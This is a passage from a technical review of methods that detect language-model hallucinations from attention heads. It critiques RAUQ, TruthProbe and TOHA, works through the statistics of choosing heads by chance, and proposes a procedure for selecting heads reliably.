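The first part is the perplexity score, and the second depends only on the answer's length. With α = 0.2, the second part is 0 for a one-token answer, 0.80 for two tokens and 1.45 for ten. If wrong answers to these questions tend to be longer, length alone could raise the score's AUROC well above perplexity's.

Hajji and colleagues found that averaging over the prompt gave nearly the same results as averaging over all earlier tokens, and they attribute this to generally low attention weights. That fits the length explanation. Setting every attention weight to zero and recalculating the AUROC would test it. They also chose α to maximize AUROC on the same benchmarks, which favours RAUQ over methods with nothing to tune. They don't report which heads RAUQ selected for each kind of error, so we can't tell from the experiment whether errors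 of knowledge and errors against a source affect the same heads.

### Head numbers mean nothing between unrelated models

A transformer layer adds up the contributions of its heads, so their order doesn't matter. If one head contributes (3, 1) to the residual stream and another contributes (−1, 2), the total is (2, 3) in either order. If head 3 and head 7 in a layer were swapped, along with their parameters, the model would therefore produce the same text.

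Grouped-query attention limits the possible orders, because heads that share keys and values have to stay together, but each layer of Llama-3.1 8B still has 8! × (4!)⁸, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, equivalent orders. In separately trained models, the position of a head with a given function is therefore random. If head 10 is informative in two unrelated models, that is not evidence that the two heads do the same job.

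Van Dijk found no combination of layer and head number that the probe had selected in all three models. This isn't evidence that the models detect errors differently, because heads with the same function could be at different positions in each model, and the models don't all have the same number of heads per layer. The probe occasionally selected the same position in two models, such as head 10 of layer 14 on TruthfulQA in Llama-3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, but nothing suggests that the matching heads have anything else in common.

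Depth is easier to compare because each layer uses the output of the layers before it, so layers can't normally swap places. The middle third of the layers contained 54% of the heads van Dijk's probe selected in Llama-3.2 3B, 46% in Mistral 7B and 36% in Qwen3 4B. An even spread would put 33% there, so the selected heads are clearly concentrated in the middle layers in Llama but barely so in Qwen.

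To find matching heads in two models, researchers would have to compare what the heads do. They could run both models on the same text, record the previous-token attention of every head, and look for pairs whose attention rises and falls at the same words. They could then test whether both heads in a pair also react to errors.

### Truth scores within a model lineage

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so each head keeps its position and most of its parameters. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, tested whether the heads also keep their information about errors. They gave models a context, a question and a correct or hallucinated answer, then trained a linear probe on each head's vector at the last token of the answer. A head's "truth score" is its probe's accuracy on examples not used to train it.

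The researchers compared Vicuna 7B, a chat model based on Llama 2, with two descendants that also process images, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. They did the same for Qwen2.5 7B and two of its descendants. The table shows the correlations between the truth scores of heads at the same position.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Base model and descendants, same dataset | 0.77–0.98 |
| Vicuna and descendants, different datasets | 0.51–0.64 |
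| Vicuna and Mistral 7B, different datasets | 0.04–0.08 |

A head that is informative in the base model tends to be informative in models derived from it. The correlation with Mistral is close to zero, as we would expect if the order of heads is arbitrary. Mistral may have just as many informative heads in other positions.

Changing the dataset lowers the correlation considerably, even between models of the same lineage. At a correlation of 0.51 to 0.64, one set of scores accounts for only 26% to 41% of the variation in the other. Comparing Vicuna's scores on two datasets would show how much of the drop comes from the data and how much from fine-tuning.

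The truth scores may also reflect answer length rather than truth. In the published examples from HaluEval, one of the datasets, the right answer is a two-word name and the hallucinated answer is a full sentence. If this difference is common in the dataset, a probe could score well by recognizing long answers, and the heads' sensitivity to length could carry over just as reliably as any sensitivity to truth.

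Choi and colleagues attribute the inheritance to how little the heads' parameters change. By their measure, the average difference between two models' weights is about 0.03 within the Vicuna lineage and 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. The small difference within the lineage supports their explanation, but the large one is harder to interpret because shuffling the heads in a copy of a model would also make it appear very different from the original.

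They also argue that fine-tuning preserves the informative heads because it mainly changes early layers, and 16 of LLaVA-1.5's 20 highest-scoring heads are in layers 10 to 31. But that range covers 22 of the model's 32 layers, so about 14 of 20 randomly chosen heads would also be there.

### Can one model's probes work in an unrelated model?

Choi and colleagues next applied Vicuna's probes directly to Mistral. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.10 with those from Mistral's own probes. They then fitted a rotation to bring Vicuna's probe weights as close as possible to Mistral's and applied it to every head, which raised the correlation to 0.31. They conclude that the two models partly share information about truthfulness but represent it differently.

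Using a rotation is reasonable because the individual numbers in a head's output have no fixed meaning. Rotating a head's values and reversing the rotation in its slice of the output projection leaves the model unchanged. But each head can have its own rotation, and the researchers used one for all of them. Their calculation also pairs heads by number, so it matches head 10 of a Vicuna layer with head 10 of the corresponding Mistral layer, although the two have no special connection.

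The correlation may be higher because the rotation uses Mistral's own probe weights, which could make Vicuna's probes more like typical Mistral probes without matching any heads. Repeating the calculation after shuffling Vicuna's heads would test this. If the correlation still rose to 0.31, the increase would be weak evidence that the models share truthful heads.

### Do the truth scores belong to single heads?

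The truth scores also may not describe individual heads. Choi and colleagues write in one place that they probed the head outputs, but in another that they took the vector after the output projection and cut it into as many pieces as there are heads. Those pieces don't correspond to heads, because the projection has already mixed the heads' outputs.

Suppose a layer has two heads whose outputs are the single numbers 1 and 2. The projection multiplies the first by (1, 3) and the second by (2, −1), and adds the results:

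1 × (1, 3) + 2 × (2, −1) = (5, 1)

Splitting the result in two gives 5 and 1. The 5 is the sum of 1 from the first head and 4 from the second, so a probe on it would read both heads. In a model with 32 heads per layer, every piece can contain contributions from all 32.

The paper's formula for changing the model also fits this description, since it scales the pieces and adds them directly to the residual stream without a projection. If the researchers' code did the same, their results concern blocks of numbers in each layer's attention output, and "inherited heads" is the wrong name. The correlations within a lineage could still be high, because fine-tuning also changes the output projection little. Recalculating the truth scores from vectors taken before the projection would show whether individual heads also keep their scores within a lineage.

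### Changing a model with its ancestor's scores

Choi and colleagues used the truth scores to reduce errors with a method called TruthProbe. It multiplies each head's vector, or each piece of the layer's output, by a gate:

gate = 1 + λ × normalized truth score

The number λ sets the strength of the change. In one version, the normalized score is the head's truth score minus the average for its layer. If a head scores 0.70, the layer average is 0.62 and λ is 6, the gate is 1.48, so the vector becomes 48% longer. A head that scores below the average gets a gate under 1.

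The researchers applied the scores from a base model to image-processing models derived from it. The table shows accuracy on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, and the share of picture descriptions that mention an object that isn't there.

| Model | POPE accuracy | Descriptions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.9% → 86.7% | 23.0% → 17.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 87.7% → 88.3% | 13.4% → 11.2% |
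| Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct | 87.6% → 88.1% | 13.2% → 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-Omni | 85.1% → 87.3% | 11.4% → 10.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 88.6% → 88.6% | 9.4% → 9.8% |

The changes are mostly small improvements, but LLaVA-1.5 became slightly less accurate on POPE, and Qwen3-VL hallucinated objects in slightly more descriptions. In Qwen2.5-VL-Omni, fewer descriptions contained a hallucinated object, but the share of object mentions that were hallucinated rose from 5.3% to 5.9%. The largest improvement, in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, would be more convincing with a count of the correct objects mentioned, since a model can also avoid errors by mentioning fewer objects.

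A gain in accuracy on text can still leave a model no better than guessing. On HaluEval, a model judges whether an answer is right or hallucinated, and half the answers belong to each class, so guessing would score 50%. TruthProbe raised Vicuna's accuracy from 38.9% to 48.5% using truth scores from Llama 2. The reported precision and recall imply that it also raised the share of answers Vicuna put in the positive class from 21% to 70%. Qwen2.5 7B did get clearly above 50%, reaching 58.9%, when the researchers used ten times as many examples to calculate its own truth scores.

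To check whether the choice of heads matters, the researchers replaced the truth scores with random numbers. Accuracy on POPE fell to 86.1% for LLaVA-1.5 and 87.1% for LLaVA-NeXT, below the unmodified models. But the random gates ranged from 0 to 2, so they could reduce some heads' output almost to zero, while TruthProbe's gates for these models on POPE stayed between 1 and 1.3. The comparison therefore mainly shows that large random changes lower accuracy. Shuffling the real truth scores among the heads would keep the gates the same size and test only whether it matters which heads receive them.

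Scores from a base model worked about as well on POPE as scores from the descendant itself. This would happen if the descendant inherited its useful heads from the base model, but also if the exact scores hardly mattered. Vicuna's results on HaluEval fit the second explanation better, because Llama 2's scores raised Vicuna's accuracy by 9.6 percentage points while Vicuna's own scores lowered it by 0.4.

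None of these experiments tests whether a model's descendants inherit its uncertainty-aware heads, because truth scores don't measure previous-token attention. Researchers could test this with little compute by comparing the heads RAUQ selects in Llama-3.1 8B and in its instruction-tuned version. They would also need to check whether attention in those heads falls at errors in both models.

### Results on different models

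Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on nine models, seven of them base models. The table shows how much RAUQ's mean PRR exceeds perplexity's for each kind of task.

| Model | Questions | Summaries | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-2 360M | 0.054 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.068 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.015 | −0.040 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.072 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.038 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
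| Falcon-3 10B | 0.036 | 0.000 | 0.025 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.037 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

RAUQ leads on questions and translation in every model, although sometimes by a tiny margin. On summaries its lead is small or absent, and perplexity does better on Qwen. RAUQ's rule therefore works across several model families, at least for short answers and translations. These figures include the effect of carrying confidence forward from token to token, so they don't isolate what the heads add. The published counts of selected heads cover only Llama-3.1 8B, so they don't show whether the choice is as stable in the other models.

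One of the two instruction-tuned models, GPT-OSS 20B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which has several feed-forward networks in a layer and sends each token through only a few of them. Its attention heads work in the usual way. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that similar attention patterns exist in mixture-of-experts models. The evidence is weak, because RAUQ gives attention little weight in instruction-tuned models and scored about the same as average token entropy, which ignores attention. The scores for RAUQ and entropy were 0.406 and 0.399 on questions, 0.196 and 0.180 on summaries, and 0.525 and 0.532 on translation.

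RAUQ is harder to apply to hybrid models, which use ordinary attention in only some layers. The other layers use a design that needs less compute, such as linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of calculating a softmax weight for each earlier token. Those layers have no previous-token weight for RAUQ to use. Qwen3.5 9B, for example, has ordinary attention in only 8 of its 32 layers. If these are evenly spaced, about three are in the middle third of the model, so RAUQ would have about three heads to use instead of 13.

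A trained detector can still find errors using only the remaining attention layers. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* applies its detector to the 128 heads in those eight layers of Qwen3.5 9B, and reports an AUROC of 0.977 on POPE and 0.960 on picture descriptions. On the descriptions, a linear probe on the model's last hidden state did slightly better, at 0.973. The detector doesn't use the other 24 layers, which may contain further information about errors.

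Vazhentsev and colleagues intend the version of RAUQ that uses integrated gradients for models without ordinary attention, but they tested it only on Llama-3.1 8B, which has ordinary attention in every layer.

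## How can heads be selected reliably?

The best of 1,024 attention heads can look useful even if none of them carries information about errors. On 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the best head would reach an AUROC of about 0.63 by chance. Researchers therefore have to test the heads they select on new answers and compare them with simpler choices, such as random heads or all heads. Published studies take most of these precautions, but none described here takes all of them.

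### How good the best useless head looks

Suppose a head's values have nothing to do with whether an answer is correct. Its true AUROC is 0.5, but in a limited sample the measured AUROC will be somewhat higher or lower. With n₁ incorrect and n₀ correct answers, its standard deviation is

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀))

For 100 answers of each kind, this is √(201/120,000) ≈ 0.041, so one useless head will usually score between 0.42 and 0.58. But the highest of 1,024 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean. The best useless head therefore reaches about 0.5 + 3.25 × 0.041 = 0.63. Smaller samples give luck more room:

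| Answers of each kind | Standard deviation | Best of 1,024 useless heads | Best of 118 useless heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.132 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.082 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The last column allows for correlation between heads. Two heads that nearly always agree have effectively one chance to score well by luck. Guo and colleagues estimate about 3.7 distinct patterns per layer, which gives about 118 for the 32 layers of Llama-3.1 8B if the layers are independent. Correlation between layers would lower this rough figure further, but some of the correlation within layers comes from real information about truth, which useless heads wouldn't share, so the figure for useless heads could be higher.

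Correlation between heads also makes chance results harder to recognize. When one head scores well by chance, the heads that closely resemble it do too, so 20 high scores in one layer may all come from the same coincidence.

Selection exaggerates the performance of useful heads as well. If every head had a true AUROC of 0.60, the best one would appear to reach about 0.73 on 200 answers, then fall back to 0.60 on new ones. Performance therefore has to be measured on answers that weren't used to choose the heads. The same applies to choosing a layer, a measure or the number of heads. Trying five unrelated measures on 1,024 heads gives 5,120 scores to choose from, which raises the highest AUROC expected by chance on 200 answers from 0.63 to 0.65.

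### Five samples, three different winners

A ranking of heads can also change with the questions used. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) tested this on LLaMA-7B with five random sets of 100 TruthfulQA questions. They used attention to improve the model's choice between answers, not to detect errors.

Their method builds on DoLa, which compares the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability rises between the two. One version picks the earlier layer with the lowest attention entropy at each token. The researchers calculated this entropy from one head number at a time and ranked the 32 head numbers by the resulting score.

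| Set of questions | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head 6 | Head 1 | Head 22 |
| 2 | Head 1 | Head 15 | Head 10 |
| 3 | Head 26 | Head 6 | Head 5 |
| 4 | Head 6 | Head 22 | Head 26 |
| 5 | Head 6 | Head 26 | Head 22 |

Head 6 came first in three sets. If the rankings were random, any head number would do this less than 1% of the time, so the difference is probably real. But someone with only the second set would have chosen head 1 and left head 6 out of the top three. The second and third sets have no top-three head in common.

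"Head 6" refers to eight heads with no particular connection, one in each of the eight layers the method chooses among. One of them may be responsible for the result, or several together.

On the full set of questions, head 6 scored 38.4%, compared with 36.8% for the average of all heads and 30.5% for DoLa. Sakai and colleagues had picked heads 6, 24 and 26 because the layers they selected agreed least with those selected by the average. That rule needs no labels, but it isn't reliable, since head 24 never reached the top three in the five sets. In Mistral 7B, using the first half of the heads, the second half or all of them gave identical scores.

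Some head rankings stabilize after a few hundred examples or fewer. *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (2026) selects heads for finding relevant documents. The top eight heads in one layer matched the final list after 100 examples on one dataset and 250 on another. The smaller samples came from the same data as the final list, which makes agreement more likely. A list of documents may also give a clearer signal for selecting heads than error labels do.

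### TOHA measures how an answer connects to its prompt

In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) use about 100 labelled answers to select heads. Their detector, TOHA, is meant to flag answers that a supplied text doesn't support. It measures how strongly the answer's tokens connect to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens.

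For each head, TOHA defines the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention weight from the later token to the earlier one. It sets the distances between prompt tokens to zero, because the researchers expect those connections to add mostly noise. It then finds the shortest set of links that attaches every answer token to the prompt. The head's score is the total length of these links divided by the number of answer tokens. Scores range from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean stronger connections.

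In the "Ottawa is in" example, "Ottawa" is the prompt and "is in" is the answer so far. Suppose the attention weight from "is" to "Ottawa" is 0.40.

| Link | Attention weight | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| "is" to "Ottawa" | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| "in" to "Ottawa" | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| "in" to "is" | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The shortest solution links "in" to "is" and "is" to "Ottawa". Its length is 0.93, so the score is 0.93/2 ≈ 0.47.

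The method's name comes from topology, the study of how things connect. TOHA can also calculate its score by raising a distance threshold from zero and noting each distance at which separate groups of tokens join. Bazarova and colleagues prove that the sum of these distances equals the total length of the shortest links.

The same drop in previous-token attention can affect TOHA and RAUQ differently. Suppose the weight from "in" to "is" falls from 0.67 to 0.10. If the lost attention goes to "Ottawa", TOHA's score falls from 0.47 to 0.40, because the answer is more closely tied to the prompt. If it goes to "in" itself, the score rises to 0.68. Under RAUQ, both drops would count as the same sign of uncertainty.

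### How TOHA picks its heads

TOHA ranks heads by their average score on hallucinated answers minus their average score on supported ones, largest difference first. It then averages the scores of the top N heads, for each N from one to ten, and keeps the N that gives the highest AUROC on the labelled answers. To score a new answer, it averages the scores of the selected heads.

This leaves little room for overfitting, because every selected head has the same weight and a high score always counts as a sign of hallucination. But the ranking and the number of heads are both chosen using the same 100 answers. With 50 hallucinated and 50 non-hallucinated answers, the best of the useless heads would reach an AUROC of about 0.69 by chance. The researchers test on separate answers and repeat the experiment with five random splits, so these chance scores don't inflate the reported results, but they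 could still cause useless heads to be selected.

The table compares TOHA on Llama-2 13B with max entropy, which uses only token probabilities, and with a linear probe trained on 100 labelled answers.

| Dataset | TOHA | Max entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversations about a text) | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| SQuAD (questions about a text) | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| MS MARCO (long answers) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
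| XSum (one-sentence summaries) | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| CNN/DM (news summaries) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

TOHA does best on all five datasets, but its lead is large only on CoQA and SQuAD. Those two are easier because their labeling leaves out partly correct answers. An answer counts as supported only if it matches the reference exactly, and as hallucinated only if it has little overlap with the reference and GPT-4o confirms the error. Exact matches may also be shorter than hallucinated answers, and the researchers don't report how well length alone would detect hallucinations.

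The weaker results on the other datasets may be partly due to luck in selecting heads. A head with a true AUROC of 0.90 will stand out among useless heads that reach 0.69 by chance, but a head with a true AUROC of 0.65 may not. Bazarova and colleagues suggest that the results are weaker because unsupported tokens make up only a small part of a long answer. More labelled answers would improve the results only if selection were the problem. In their tests, performance stayed mostly stable as the labelled set grew from 50 answers, which favours their explanation.

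### Do TOHA's heads work on other datasets?

In plots comparing three datasets, the same four heads of Mistral 7B and the same three heads of Llama-2 7B separated hallucinated from supported answers. When the researchers ranked heads by entropy or two other measures, the best heads on MS MARCO did not stand out on CoQA. Whether selected heads work on another dataset therefore depends partly on the measure used to select them.

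For Mistral 7B, Bazarova and colleagues also selected heads on one dataset and tested them on another. On CNN/DM and XSum, the results didn't differ significantly from those of heads selected on the same dataset (the lowest p-value was 0.134).

This is weak evidence for CNN/DM, where TOHA's AUROC was 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.09. With five runs in each condition and similar variation in both, a difference would have to exceed about 0.13 to be significant, so even a fall from 0.60 to chance level (0.50) would not be significant. On XSum the threshold is about 0.07, so the test is more informative. For the other three datasets, where TOHA usually works better, the researchers describe the results as competitive but don't report p-values.

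TOHA can also work without labels, by using the model's four strongest copying heads, also called induction heads. The researchers tried these because the heads TOHA selects with labels are often among the strongest copying heads. Copying heads tend to attend to the first token when they have nothing to copy, and the selected heads often did so in hallucinated answers.

| Model and dataset | Heads selected with labels | Four copying heads |
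|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, CoQA | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Llama-2 7B, MS MARCO | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B, CoQA | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B, MS MARCO | 0.76 | 0.66 |

Labels add little in Llama-2 but at least 0.10 in Mistral. Attention to the first token can't be the whole signal. If that token counts as part of the prompt, a weight of 1 on it gives a distance of zero, just as a perfect link to the source does. The score rises only if hallucinated tokens attend to the first token less strongly than supported tokens attend to their sources.

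Other heads also carry information. An L1 probe trained on TOHA's scores from every head of Mistral 7B reached 0.98 on CoQA and 0.86 on MS MARCO, about 0.10 more than TOHA. The researchers chose a few heads mainly because scoring every head is slow. They don't compare TOHA with randomly chosen heads or with a plain average of all heads, so it is unclear how much its choice of heads contributes to its performance.

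### Five ways to choose heads

Most methods in the literature belong to one of five families.

| Rule | Labels | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention statistic, as in RAUQ | None | One run per text | Picks heads with a certain habit, whether or not they react to errors |
| Rank heads one at a time, as in TOHA | 50 to several thousand | One run per answer, plus a score or small probe for each head | Lucky heads and near-copies rank high |
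| L1 probe on all heads | Hundreds to tens of thousands | One run per answer, plus training | Drops informative near-copies and fits one dataset too closely |
| Rank by effect of changing a head | Prompts with a known outcome | At least one run per head and prompt | Misses heads that have backups and heads that only reflect an error |
| No selection | None | One run per answer | Opposite signals cancel |

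A rule without labels works best when researchers know which function they are looking for. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that respond to words in pictures, because an image model can label a picture of a cat as a goose if "Goose" is written on it. They added text to unlabelled pictures and measured which heads responded to it. Making those heads attend less to the picture improved accuracy on such misleading images by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by at most 1%. For errors, it is less clear which function to look for, because copying heads matter mainly when the answer should come from a supplied text.

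An L1 probe needs enough answers to choose reliably among hundreds of heads. Van Dijk had only 216 TruthfulQA answers for models with at least 672 heads. Testing on answers outside the training data keeps chance patterns in that data from inflating the reported AUROC, but it doesn't make the list of selected heads reliable.

More labels don't stop probes from doing worse on new datasets either. Ostmeier and colleagues used up to 30,000 training examples per dataset, yet their probe's AUROC fell by 0.131 on average on a different dataset. The drop was 0.176 for a probe on Lookback Lens ratios and 0.299 for one on hidden states.

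Intervention takes the most computation. Testing 1,024 heads one at a time on 100 prompts takes 102,400 runs, while recording all their attention takes 100. Selection can be stable on simple tasks. In the letter-counting experiment on Pythia-410M, Li and colleagues selected heads with several random seeds. When the letters were in random order, three seeds gave sets of eight, seven and six heads, and each pair of sets had five or six heads in common. Random sets of eight and seven from the model's 384 heads would share 0.15 heads on average.

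Changing the order of the letters mattered much more. With one fixed order, the method selected a single head in all five seeds. With another, it selected 12 heads in all five, and the first head wasn't among them. So a selection can be stable across seeds and still change completely when the input changes.

Which heads are selected also depends on the details of the intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) compares two ways of ranking heads by replacing their outputs. Of the heads that at least one method selected, both selected 44.2%.

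Using every head avoids these problems only if most heads react in the same direction. HeadEntropy's plain average had a mean AUROC 0.090 higher than token entropy's, but token entropy did better on Llama-3.1 8B. Equal weights are also safer when labels are scarce. Guo and colleagues took one head from each layer and compared a plain average over layers with learned weights. The two performed almost equally with all the training data, but weights learned from a sixteenth of it gave an AUROC 0.002 to 0.092 lower than the plain average.

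### A procedure for selecting heads

The eight steps below combine precautions from several studies with some new proposals.

1. Choose the measure and its direction before looking at the labels. Ostmeier and colleagues decided in advance that diffuse attention would count as a sign of error. Their direction could still be wrong for a particular model, and anyone who uses labelled answers to correct it should leave those answers out of the final test.

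2. Set aside the test answers, then repeat the selection on different parts of the remaining data. Guo and colleagues select heads on random resamples of the training data and fix their choices before scoring the test answers. However, resamples of the same answers overlap, so a head that was lucky in the full sample will be lucky in most of them. Two halves with no answers in common give a stricter test, like the one in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*.

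3. Shuffle the correct and incorrect labels and repeat the whole selection many times. This shows how high the best head scores by luck, with the real correlations between heads included. Van Dijk shuffled labels to check a finished detector. Repeating the selection as well is a proposal.

4. Compare the overlap between selections with chance. Two random sets of 20 heads from 1,024 share 20 × 20/1,024 ≈ 0.4 heads on average, and share three or more less than 1% of the time. If both selections come from the same 13 layers, the average rises to about 1. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence against prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, is a good example of such reporting. Separate training runs shared 73.6% of their selected heads, compared with 20% for random selections of the same size.

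5. On the test answers, compare the selected heads with random heads from the same layers, with all heads, and with token probabilities alone. Guo and colleagues tested random heads, while Hajji and colleagues tested the mean of all heads and perplexity. None of the studies described here reports all three comparisons for one detector. If random heads do as well, the selection adds nothing.

6. Control for answer length. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier on length alone, which reached an AUROC of at most 0.555 on their true and false statements, so length explains little of their result. A stricter test, which is a proposal, would calculate the AUROC only from pairs of correct and incorrect answers of similar length. A head that reacts only to length would then score about 0.5.

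7. Hold out whole datasets. Ostmeier and colleagues trained their probes on three datasets and kept two others, on fact-checking and mathematics, entirely for testing. One held-out dataset may not be enough. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) selects heads using data about whether one sentence follows from another, then uses them to detect hallucinations. Its results vary considerably from one dataset to the next.

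8. Select heads afresh for each independently trained model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares the heads of a small eight-layer model with those of 50 separately trained versions, and finds them less stable than the residual stream. Within a lineage, the base model's heads are a sensible starting point, but researchers should check on new answers from the fine-tuned model that they still do better than random ones. This check is also a proposal.

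A detector that fails one of these steps can still be useful. If two halves of the data give different heads but both selections work on new datasets, many heads probably carry the signal, and the list of selected heads means little. If both halves give the same heads but those heads add nothing to token probabilities, the heads may behave consistently without improving detection. A selection that works only on its original dataset can still be useful there, as long as the questions and answers stay similar.
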